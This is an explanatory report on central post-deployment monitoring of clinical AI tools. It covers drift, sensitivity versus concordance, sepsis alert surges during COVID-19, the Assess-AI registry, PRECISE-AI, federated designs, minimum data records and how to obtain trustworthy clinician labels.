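# Monitoring clinical AI centrally after deployment and warning its users

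## What central monitoring does and why clinical AI needs it

Central monitoring of clinical AI means collecting one AI tool's results from many hospitals, checking them against what clinicians found in the same patients, and warning the tool's users when its accuracy falls. Clinical AI tools read scans, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission, or recommend treatments. Developers test them before sale, mostly on stored data. But hospitals' patients, machines and practices keep changing, so a tool that was accurate when installed can become less accurate without anyone noticing.

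Clinical AI is now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-enabled devices by early December 2025. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 34 of these had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. As far as public records show, routine use is the first chance to observe how most of these products work on new patients.

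### From scan to warning

For example, an AI tool might flag bleeding in the brain on CT scans. A patient who has hit her head is scanned at a site, meaning any hospital, clinic or imaging centre that uses the tool, and the tool either flags the scan or does not. A radiologist later reads the same scan and writes a report. The report supplies the label, which is the finding used to judge the tool's output for this patient. A label inferred from records in this way is called a surrogate label, and it costs less than one that an expert assigns for the purpose.

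The site sends the output and the label to the monitoring centre, the body or service that gathers results from many sites and tests them. It should also send the date, the scanner model and the version of the tool, which an investigator will want later. The centre compares outputs with labels to measure performance, then compares that performance with the baseline, the reference level for later results. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write this second comparison as a hypothesis test. Let M₀ be the performance at baseline, M₁ the performance now, and τ the largest fall that is clinically acceptable. The centre assumes that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and rejects this assumption only when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The margin τ matters because, with enough scans, a test for any difference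 at all would detect falls too small to affect a patient.

When the test crosses its limit, the centre gets an alarm, a statistical signal that stays inside the system. Someone then has to find out whether the tool got worse, the patients changed or the labels went wrong. If the problem is real, the centre sends a warning to the sites, the developer and, where appropriate, the regulator. A site can respond by switching the tool off, or by telling its radiologists not to be reassured when the tool doesn't flag a scan. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to managing such products after sale, recommends deciding most of this beforehand: which measures to track, in which patient groups, on how many cases, and what happens when a result crosses a threshold. It suggests a monthly review for routine monitoring and closer attention after an update.

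A hospital could in principle do all this alone, but it may see too few cases to tell a decline in the tool's performance from chance. Suppose the tool normally catches nine bleeds in ten and drops to eight in ten. A site that sees ten bleeds a month should expect one miss a month before the drop and two after it. But chance alone produces two or more misses in about a quarter of the months when the tool is working normally, and one or none in more than a third of the months after the drop. Fifty such sites together see 500 bleeds a month, and their expected misses rise from 50 to 100, an increase that chance alone would almost never produce. However, a fault at only one of the fifty sites barely changes the total, so the centre also has to track each site's results separately.

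### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the centre has received 1,000 scans, 10% of which show bleeding, and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 90 true positives | 45 false alarms | 135 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 misses | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Concordance is the share of all cases in which the tool's output matches the label, here 945 of 1,000, or 94.5%.

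Concordance is the easiest of the four to explain, but it is a poor basis for an alarm. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the tool misses 20 bleeds instead of 10, yet concordance only drops from 94.5% to 93.5%. If specificity slips from 95% to 94% instead, the tool raises nine extra false alarms and concordance drops almost as far, to 93.6%. The missed bleeds matter much more, because they can kill, while false alarms are a nuisance to the radiologist. If false alarms happened to drop by ten in the month when the misses doubled, concordance would not change at all. Even a tool that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

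All of this happens because the 900 scans without bleeding far outnumber the 100 with bleeding, which matter most. The centre therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity separately. It also needs labels for scans that the tool did not flag, because the bleeds it missed are among them.

### Why accuracy falls

Drift is a change over time in a clinical AI tool's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and disease. Degradation is a fall in the tool's accuracy or clinical usefulness compared with its baseline. Drift often causes degradation, but a tool can also remain accurate and useful when it is used on new kinds of patients.

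*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies drift by what changes. Here X is the input, such as an image or a set of blood results, and Y is whether the patient has the disease. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the chance of disease given a particular input, P(Y | X), stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of disease, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs stays the same among patients with the disease and among those without it. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now indicates a different chance of disease. Real events seldom fit neatly into one category, but the scheme helps an investigator decide where to look.

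New equipment is the most obvious source of covariate shift. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of an algorithm that performs worse after a hospital moves from a 1.5-tesla MRI machine to a 3-tesla one. A software upgrade on a mammography machine can have a similar effect. A new patient mix also causes covariate shift, as when a hospital applies a model trained on elderly people to a younger population.

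Disease frequency changes with the seasons, and Dolin and colleagues give influenza as an example. If only the frequency changes, a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but its positive predictive value changes. If the share of bleeds in the table were halved to 5%, the tool would find 45 of the 50 bleeds and raise false alarms for about 48 of the 950 other patients. Fewer than half of its flags would be correct, down from two thirds. Risk scores can also become inaccurate. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained where 10% of patients develop sepsis, which may understate the risk in a hospital where 20% do.

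Changes in medical practice produce concept shift. A new guideline may redefine a disease, so that a patient with the same test results gets a different diagnosis. The effect on a model can be hard to detect. Guan and colleagues review a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients correctly from low to high risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. Monitoring only the ranking would have missed this drift.

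Sometimes the tool itself changes. An update can erase part of what a model had learned about a rare condition or a particular group of patients, an effect that engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Language models from outside suppliers can also give different answers over time. When researchers put questions from a radiology training examination to OpenAI's GPT-4, a model since superseded, and repeated them some months later, it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This does not by itself show that the model got worse, but a hospital would want to know about such instability.

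A data feed can also simply break. For example, a laboratory link might start sending blanks or default values instead of results, and a sepsis model would still calculate its scores from them. Guan and colleagues call such sudden breakdowns hard failures, to distinguish them from the soft failures caused by slow shifts in the data.

Finally, the way users respond to an unchanged tool may change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) links poorly validated sepsis tools to alert fatigue, in which clinicians who have seen too many alerts respond less to patients who are deteriorating. Comparing the tool's outputs with labels would not reveal this, so Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to track treatment patterns, delays and patient outcomes as well.

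The speed at which clinical AI tools decline varies a great deal. Guan and colleagues report a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which four models for predicting deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. Conteh and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays that was mediocre from the start and did not get much worse. They measured it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when a tool ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The tool scored above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in real hospitals, where it stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use. A monitoring centre that took the first of those weeks as its baseline would have found no decline, which is a good reason to compare a tool with its advertised performance as well as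 with its own past.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Many hospitals went through several of these changes at once in the early months of COVID-19. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. The model, made by the leading US vendor of electronic health records, scores hospital patients to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

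The researchers collected scores from 24 hospitals to check whether the numbers matched the nurses' reports and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, which were Michigan, New York University, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. The data ran from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. For every hospital, the researchers used an alert threshold of 6 and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

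Three weeks before that date, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day, equal to 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day, or 21% of patients. By the fifth week there were 1,504 alerts a day, or 23% of patients. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, but the changes at smaller ones were mixed.

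Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the patients who disappeared from the wards would ever have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts, spread over 6,634 patients, would come to 14%. The observed figure was 21%, so the other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who were there, in how the model scored them, or in both.

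Wong and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not measure accuracy, so their study is not evidence that the model degraded, although it is sometimes cited as such. The extra alerts may have been correct, because many patients were gravely ill, or false, if COVID-19 produced the signs that the model associates with sepsis in patients without sepsis. The counts do show when the burden on staff rose, that it rose sharply, and that it did not rise equally everywhere. They are also available immediately, without waiting for labels. In the pooled figures, the share of patients with alerts had already reached 15% in the second week after the first case, before Michigan acted on its nurses' complaints. The researchers also point out that even accurate alerts might have worked badly, since many hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection.

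The CT example has the same ambiguity. When sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, flags per 1,000 scans drop from 135 to 125. They would drop by the same amount if the tool were working properly but the month had 88 bleeds instead of 100.

Only labels can separate the two cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* checked a sepsis model against a standard clinical definition in 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. At the chosen alert threshold, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. Positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Nobody could have calculated these figures from the number of alerts alone, least of all the share of sepsis cases the model missed (38%).

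### How many hospitals and manufacturers monitor

The latest national figures on monitoring come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. Of those hospitals, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after installation, with 58% doing so for all or most of their models and about 20% for some or a few. Another 18% did not know.

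These numbers probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their AI. The question combined evaluation and monitoring, so a hospital that checked a model only once, a month after switching it on, could truthfully answer yes. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond. The survey left out AI that runs separately from the health record, which may exclude many imaging tools. In the 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals using AI to interpret images got it solely from sources other than their records vendor, though their article covers adoption and not monitoring. Chang and colleagues also found that larger hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to report local checks for accuracy and bias. This supports the case for a central service, because the hospitals with the fewest cases to learn from are also less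 likely to check.

Two other figures need careful reading. Conteh and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, state that in 2024 only 58.1% of hospitals did any monitoring after installation. This is so close to the federal figure for "all or most models" that it may well be the same figure without that qualification. Conteh and colleagues also state that 61% of hospitals assessed accuracy after deployment. That figure comes from a Health Affairs study by Nong and colleagues, which used the 2023 survey, according to MedTech Dive. It includes hospitals that may have evaluated their models only once, so it does not measure continuous monitoring.

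The evidence on manufacturers is thinner. They have a legal duty of post-market surveillance, which means tracking a device's safety and performance after sale. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 of them (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Dolin and colleagues draw on this figure when they write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a surveillance plan. But a manufacturer can have a plan without such a study, and it can have either without mentioning it in the summary. Omissions are common, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that most devices had no study design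 or timing in the summary or in a peer-reviewed publication. The 9% therefore describes only what is publicly reported, and the true share of products with a working plan is unknown.

A plan on file also would not guarantee that anyone is measuring accuracy. *The lucent yet opaque challenge* notes that surveillance in practice focuses on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths. If a tool goes from missing 10 bleeds in 100 to missing 20, users would not notice a malfunction, and each miss on its own would look like an error the tool was expected to make.

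Efforts to fill the gap in the United States include the radiology registry Assess-AI and the federal research programme PRECISE-AI. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) describes the newest effort, in which ECRI, a nonprofit organisation, plans to work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. In November 2026, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the framework. Meanwhile, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take a device offline.

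## Choosing who runs the monitoring and what data sites send

A manufacturer, a professional registry, an independent platform or a hospital can monitor a clinical AI tool. Each holds different data and has a different stake in the result, so the choice affects what the monitoring can detect and how far users should trust it.

### Four possible operators

| Operator | What it can see | What it usually lacks | Its interest in the result | Who pays |
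|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its own tool's outputs, versions and errors at many sites | Clinicians' findings | Bad results can cost it sales | The manufacturer, which can pass the cost on in its prices |
| Professional registry | Outputs and reports from many sites, for many manufacturers' tools | The images, and what happened to the patient later | It wants members and sites to value its service | Sites, through fees |
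| Independent platform | Outputs of every tool it hosts | Clinicians' findings, unless sites connect them | It needs both hospitals and manufacturers as partners | Mostly hospitals, as customers |
| Hospital | Images, reports, treatment and outcomes of its own patients | Other sites' results | It wants safe tools, but may have to admit a bad purchase | The hospital, largely in staff time |

The manufacturer knows the most about the tool, including when it released each update, and it can log every score and failed run at sites that allow this. However, it also has the clearest conflict of interest. Whoever runs the monitoring decides how large a fall in performance is unacceptable, which cases to leave out and when to tell customers. A manufacturer could delay bad news at each of these steps without falsifying anything. It does have good reasons to find faults early, including its legal duty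 of post-market surveillance and the risk of lawsuits. But if its summary reports no faults, a hospital that receives nothing else cannot tell whether the tool works or the test was too weak to find a fault.

A professional registry does not sell the tools it monitors. The main example is Assess-AI, which belongs to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional society of US radiologists. In a 2026 column, ACR describes itself as an "independent trusted third party" for monitoring manufacturers' products. That is fair in that ACR doesn't sell AI tools, but it has other interests. It charges sites for the registry, and it also runs ARCH-AI, which recognises facilities for managing AI well and includes contributing to Assess-AI among its criteria, according to Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten's *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (2026). Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI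 Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that ACR will also accredit facilities' use of AI, including their continuous monitoring, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027. These interests give ACR a reason to present its registry as sufficient, though not to make a poor tool look good.

ACR's members write the reports that supply the labels, which creates a less obvious problem. If a tool flags a small bleed that the radiologist overlooks, the registry counts the flag as a false alarm unless someone looks at the scan again.

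Some hospitals run their imaging AI through a platform, a system that hosts tools from several manufacturers. The platform's operator can see all the outputs in one place and could compare rival tools on the same scans. But it depends on manufacturers to supply those tools, which may make it reluctant to publish bad results about them. A nonprofit such as ECRI doesn't need manufacturers to supply it with tools to host, which is an argument for the framework it is planning with the FDA. A platform can also supply data to someone else's monitoring. Blackford, which runs such a platform, has partnered with Assess-AI to benchmark performance.

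The hospital has the most information about each patient and can switch a tool off immediately. A large hospital may also have enough cases to test a tool without other hospitals' data. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), a team led from Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia had language models read the reports on 29,766 head CTs to check a tool that flags brain bleeds. For hospitals that want to manage the whole process, *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes four phases: validation on the hospital's own data, deployment that begins with a limited trial, an assessment of the tool's value, and surveillance afterwards. Smaller hospitals often lack both the staff and the cases for this. At any hospital, the people who would have to report a failure may be the ones who chose the tool.

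Splitting the work is probably best. An operator that does not sell the tool should hold the records and run the tests. The manufacturer should have to supply versions, thresholds and error logs, preferably as a condition of the purchase contract, because hospitals have the most influence before they sign. The hospitals should supply the labels and review doubtful cases, since only they have full information about the patient.

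### How Assess-AI works

ACR introduced its Assess-AI registry in late 2024 and published an article on the registry's technical design in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in 2026. According to ACR's summary (2026), the registry measures how well AI outputs agree with labels from radiology reports, which are used as stand-ins for the correct answers. It supports 12 uses of imaging AI, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and neck fractures. Hospitals can't use it for tools that work on other data, such as sepsis models.

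The site first installs ACR Connect, free software that runs on a local server or in the site's private cloud. This software collects data from systems that the site already has, such as its image archive, its reporting system and its AI platform. ACR's *What Data is Used* lists four types of data:

- the AI tool's results
- the text of the radiologist's report
- metadata about the scan, such as the scanner model and settings
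- patient demographics, such as age and sex.

ACR asks sites to send data for all eligible patients, although sites may exclude international patients. If a site chose which cases to send, it could make a tool look better or worse than it is.

Small technical rules can cause a site to lose some of its data. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) describes how the software receives each type of data. The software reads the metadata from image files, waiting ten minutes after the last image arrives and ignoring any that come later. It can also fetch AI results at regular intervals as files from a web address, where the sender must keep at least the last ten. A site that keeps only ten daily files could permanently lose several days of results if the connection broke and nobody noticed for two weeks, whereas ten weekly files would cover more than two months.

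Before the data leave the site, ACR Connect replaces patient, examination and physician identifiers with codes. Only the site can translate these codes back, so it can trace a suspicious case but ACR cannot look up the patient. The software also removes the identifying details it detects in the report text, but it could miss a name. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site is responsible for proper de-identification and can preview the data before sending them. The only protected health information that ACR requires is the date of the scan, because monitoring would be impossible without it.

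The registry then has to normalise the results, converting different manufacturers' outputs into a common form. In Bialecki's examples, a result for a collapsed lung can arrive as a plain word or as a code from a shared dictionary of radiology terms. A tool can also produce several results for one scan, such as the presence, side and size of the collapsed lung, and each gets its own row. Anyone who builds such a system should check the conversion after every update. If a manufacturer changed "present" to "positive" and the conversion did not recognise the new word, the tool would seem to have stopped finding anything.

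To get the label, ACR sends the de-identified report, in its final version only, to a commercial language model, which classifies it as positive or negative for a brain bleed. The registry compares this label with the tool's output to calculate concordance. ACR acknowledges that language models make mistakes. The model's supplier cannot keep the report or train on it.

Sites see the results on dashboards. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes one that updates continuously and shows whether the image metadata, report and AI result have all arrived for each scan. Another updates monthly and shows one tool's concordance rate at one facility next to the national rate, which has a 95% confidence interval. ACR also offers comparisons with similar facilities, such as those in the same region or with the same level of trauma care. Organisations cannot see each other's figures.

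Users could easily misread the comparison with the national rate, because the interval only describes the uncertainty in that rate. Suppose 50 sites each send 100 head CTs a month, and the national concordance is 94.5%. The interval would run from about 93.9% to 95.1%. A site whose tool worked as well as everyone else's would still fall outside it by chance in about two months out of three. The comparison would also miss a bad update that reached every site in the same week, because the national rate would fall along with each site's own. Sites therefore need to follow their own rate over time, which the dashboards also allow.

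Sites also need sensitivity and specificity, because concordance can hide missed bleeds. The registry stores an output and a label for each case, so ACR could calculate both. A site can also download its own cases and calculate them itself.

Stjepanovic's guide does not describe an automatic alarm. Coombs and colleagues advise hospitals to review their figures monthly and set their own thresholds for an investigation, with a local application to help them examine cases in which the tool and the report disagree. If 20 hospitals each noticed a small decline and none thought it worth pursuing, only ACR could see the pattern. Assess-AI already performs most of the functions of a monitoring centre, but a hospital should ask ACR who tests the pooled data for a decline, how often, and whom ACR would tell.

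### What Assess-AI costs and who uses it

ACR's fees range from $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. Sites new to ACR's registries also pay a one-time fee of $500. The published fee table does not show whether the main fee is annual. The price depends far more on the number of locations than on the number of radiologists, and does not depend on the number of tools or scans. So a small hospital can probably afford the fee, and staff time may be the larger expense. Coombs and colleagues expect most of the staff work when a site joins and after changes such as a scanner upgrade or a new version of the tool.

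Participation was still small at the last public count. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated Radiology Business article from after the launch, reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were signing contracts or connecting their systems. The total is probably higher now. A national benchmark is useful only if enough sites use the same tool, and in the early years a site with an unusual product may have few or no peers to compare itself with.

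ACR's announcements and guides explain how the registry works, but they don't report how well any product has performed in it or whether it has ever caught a failing tool. For now, the argument for using Assess-AI is based on its design. In July 2026, ACR was working on an automated way to assess models that draft whole radiology reports. Assessing these models will be harder than assessing one that detects brain bleeds, because a draft report contains many findings and the radiologist's final report may be an edited copy of that draft.

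### PRECISE-AI

ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, created the more ambitious PRECISE-AI programme to develop software that detects when a clinical AI tool has become less accurate, finds the cause and corrects the tool without human oversight. ARPA-H justifies the programme in *PRECISE-AI* by stating that no clinical AI models are regularly tested while in use. Assess-AI shows that this is no longer quite true, but ARPA-H is right that hospitals have often relied on doctors to notice when a tool gets worse.

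The programme has five technical areas:

1. Extract labels automatically from clinical data.
2. Monitor the tool continuously, find the causes of degradation, and suggest or make corrections.
3. Measure how uncertain the tool's outputs are, and find better ways to communicate this to clinicians, developers and others.
4. Gather and share data across medical institutions and research teams.
5. Verify the other teams' results independently.

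ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* requires each team to work on two clinical uses in the first phase and test each at three sites. In the second phase, the team adds two more uses, with five sites each. For the third, ARPA-H plans to select among the teams and have them form new groups that cover the first three areas together. Two hospitals or clinics in the same system count as separate sites. This makes recruitment easier, but such sites may share equipment, software and reporting habits, so success there would be weaker evidence that a method works elsewhere.

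One of the programme's measures is the time-to-correct-alarm, the time between the change in the data that made the tool worse and the detection of that change. It is useful because it relates directly to the number of patients at risk. The delay depends heavily on the number of sites. Suppose a method can detect a certain fault after 250 brain bleeds, and each site sees ten a month. Fifty sites would detect it in two weeks, three sites in a little over eight months, and a single site in about two years. Waiting for labels adds to this delay, so ARPA-H prefers labels that depend only on data from soon after the tool's output.

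The measure has two limitations. With real data, nobody may know exactly when the harmful change began, so researchers also need simulations in which they introduce the fault themselves. The second limitation is that a short delay is of little use if the system constantly raises false alarms. A system that raised an alarm every day would never be more than a day late, so anyone who judges a monitoring system by its speed should also ask for its false alarm rate.

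ARPA-H lets the teams that build the monitoring define what counts as degradation for each use, and over what period. This is reasonable because labels for a brain bleed arrive within hours, while labels for a missed cancer may take years. But it also lets a team choose the test by which ARPA-H will judge it. The fifth technical area, verification, is a safeguard against this because an organisation that wins that work cannot win any of the other work.

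The law limits the plan for automatic correction. ARPA-H notes that developers may change a marketed tool's model in clinical use only if the change is part of a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has cleared, and only if the plan's conditions are met. Such a plan is an advance agreement on which updates the manufacturer may make without a new application. A monitoring centre can therefore recommend a correction to a manufacturer's product but cannot make one on its own.

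ARPA-H set a deadline of 15 January 2025 for full proposals to PRECISE-AI. It told applicants to assume a start on 1 July 2025 and three years for the first two phases, so the second phase would end in mid-2028. The agency's programme page marks the call for proposals as closed but lists no award holders or results. PRECISE-AI is therefore useful as a list of what a complete system would need, but it is not yet evidence that anyone can build one.

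ADVOCATE, a newer ARPA-H programme (September 2026), includes a supervisory agent, an AI system that oversees other AI agents in clinical use. Such an agent could react to a single dangerous output without waiting for a monthly total. But someone would have to monitor the supervisory agent too, and only labels from clinicians would reveal the errors that both systems make.

### Pooling records or leaving them on site

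Assess-AI and PRECISE-AI both pool records from many sites. In a federated design, patient data stay at each site. The monitoring centre sends each site a program, and the site runs it on its own records and returns only a summary. According to Coombs and colleagues, ACR Connect can support this kind of processing, although Assess-AI collects a record for each scan.

A federated design loses no accuracy on the simplest question, which is how well a tool performs overall. Each site could send monthly counts of its head CT tool's true positives, false alarms, misses and true negatives. Adding up these counts over 50 sites gives exactly the same national sensitivity and specificity as pooling all the records. The centre never holds a patient's report, so a break-in at the centre would expose much less.

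However, summaries can still identify patients. If a small hospital reports one missed brain bleed in March, local people may be able to guess who the patient was. The usual remedy is to withhold very small numbers, but the number of misses at a single site is nearly always very small, so the centre would lose the figures it needs most.

The bigger problem with collecting only totals is that a drop in performance is harder to investigate. Suppose national sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% and an investigator suspects a software upgrade on one type of scanner. If the centre has pooled records, she can split the existing cases by scanner software the same afternoon. If it has only four totals per site, it must write a new program to do this, send it to 50 hospitals and wait for all of them to run it. Some may have replaced their systems or deleted the old data by then.

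If the centre asked for more detailed summaries from the start, sites would send many very small counts, which would bring back the privacy problem. Five scanner models, three versions of the tool and four age groups alone make 60 combinations, each with four counts. A site with ten bleeds a month would send 240 numbers, most of them zero or one.

Errors in the labels are also harder to repair in a federated system. If ACR found that its language model had misread a common phrase, it could rerun a better model on the reports it holds. In a federated system, every site would have to do this, and sites that did it late or with a different model would seem to have a better or worse AI tool than the others. The centre would also struggle to notice if a site's program was counting wrongly, because it would see only the totals.

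Assess-AI is a compromise between the two designs. The centre holds a de-identified record of each case, while the images and the key to the patients' identities stay at the site. This arrangement is probably the best default for a new system. Where the law or a hospital's policy forbids it, a federated system can still work well if each site promises to keep its case records for several years and to rerun the centre's programs on request.

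### The minimum data record

Whichever design the centre chooses, either the centre or the site has to keep a record for each scan. Most of the items below are very easy to save at the time but may be impossible to recover a year later.

| Item | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Linking a decline to an update, or finding the other sites that have the same version |
| Threshold | Telling a change of settings from a change in the tool |
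| Scanner model and its software | Tracing a decline to new equipment or an upgrade |
| Time of the scan, the output and the report | Dating the start of a decline, or knowing whether the output was available before the radiologist wrote the report |
| Output, including the score behind it | Measuring accuracy at all, or, if only the score is missing, testing a different threshold |
| Failed runs | Noticing that the tool does not work on some scans |
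| Label and its source | Measuring accuracy, or telling a change in the labels from a change in the tool |
| Patient group, such as age and sex | Finding a decline that affects only some patients |

Bialecki's specification for Assess-AI, from October 2024, covers much of this list. It requires the tool's manufacturer, model and software version, its result, and the dates of the scan and the AI run. The scanner's model and software are optional, and so are the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity. If a site leaves these blank, nobody can tell from its records whether the tool got worse on one scanner or for older women. The list of fields for AI results has no place for a threshold or a failed run.

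The threshold matters because many tools calculate a score and flag the scan only if the score is high enough. If a site raises its CT tool's threshold to reduce false alarms, sensitivity might also fall, say from 90% to 80%. A fault that lowered all the scores would have the same two effects. If the record includes the threshold, the investigator can see the cause immediately. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one threshold to all their hospitals' sepsis scores.

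Failed runs can hide an even larger problem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 head CTs show bleeds. The tool cannot process 100 of the scans, perhaps because the patients moved, and 20 of those scans show bleeds. It flags 72 of the other 80 bleeds. If the centre receives only completed runs, it will calculate a sensitivity of 90% and see nothing wrong, even though the tool flagged only 72% of all the patients with bleeds.

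In Assess-AI, such a scan could show up as incomplete, with metadata and a report but no AI result. The site would know the result was missing, but not whether the tool had crashed, the scan had never reached it or the result had been lost on the way to the registry. A better rule is to send a record for every scan the tool should have read, with a short code for the outcome: completed, rejected, failed or never received.

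## Getting clinician labels that can be trusted

The label is the hardest item in this record to get right because, unlike a version number, it is a clinician's judgement about a patient. It may arrive late, be mistaken or be influenced by the tool's output. Bad labels can make a working tool look broken or hide a real decline in its performance.

### Where labels come from

| Source | Delay | Cost | Main errors |
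|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject button | Seconds | Clinician's attention on every case | Clinicians skip it, or click without checking |
| Signed report | Minutes to days | Low, because the site already has it | The clinician's own mistakes, vague wording, influence of the tool |
| Later test, such as pathology | Days to months | Low if the patient has the test anyway | Only some patients have the test |
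| Patient outcome | Days to years | Moderate, because someone must link records | Treatment changes the outcome |
| Blinded expert adjudication | Weeks | High | Experts disagree, and samples are small |

Clinicians can label AI results fastest with a button beside each one. But radiologists often resist requests to verify results in real time, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, a Jefferson study that used language models to check a brain-bleed tool. And if the button appears only when the tool flags a bleed, radiologists can't use it to record bleeds the tool missed.

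The signed report is the natural default source of labels for imaging because it requires no extra work from the radiologist and covers both flagged and unflagged scans. However, the clinicians may be wrong more often than the tool. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm for diabetic eye disease with human graders in Thailand's national screening programme, using 25,326 images that a panel of specialists had also graded. Among images with disease serious enough to refer, the algorithm recognised 97% and the human graders 74%. Using the graders' findings as labels would have turned at least 23 correct flags per 100 such images into false alarms.

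Later tests and outcomes avoid this problem but bring others. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow was cancer, but most patients with a clear scan never have one. Deaths within 30 days are easy to count, but the count takes 30 days to complete. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning, for example by checking how well a 30-day survival model predicts survival to day five. A decline in five-day performance is a good reason to investigate, although this check would miss a fault that affected only predictions of later deaths.

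For images, the most accurate source of labels is usually adjudication by experts who cannot see the tool's output, but it is too expensive to use for every case. A sensible system therefore uses a cheaper label for every case and has these experts adjudicate a random sample to measure how often the cheaper label is wrong.

### Language models that read reports

Reading thousands of reports by hand would also be expensive, so registries such as Assess-AI use a language model to produce surrogate labels instead. The Jefferson study, published in final form in May 2026, is the most detailed test of how much the choice of language model matters.

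The team used 29,766 head CTs taken at 14 hospitals from July 2024 to April 2025. A commercial tool made by Viz.ai had flagged 1,469 of them (4.9%) for bleeding. The team used nine language models to classify whether the impression, the short conclusion of each report, described acute bleeding. Eight were open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the ninth was a private version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team also combined the models' answers in several ways and used each combined answer as the label for the same scans.

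| Source of the label | Tool's apparent sensitivity | Tool's apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Three best models together | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% |
| At least five of all nine models | 50% | 71% |
| At least four of the eight open models | 46% | 74% |

The tool is the same in each of these rows. The percentages imply that GPT-4o found about 1,700 bleeds in the reports, while the vote of the eight open models found about 2,400.

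Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, including every one on which the tool disagreed with the vote of the eight open models. They set aside 236 (14%) as too vague or incomplete to classify. Among the other 1,490, the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly classified 85% of the reports that described bleeding and 72% of those that did not. For GPT-4o, the figures were 75% and 81%. The models would do better on ordinary reports, because the sample consisted mostly of disputed cases. One common error occurred because the prompt did not explain that bruises on the scalp do not count as "intracranial" bleeding.

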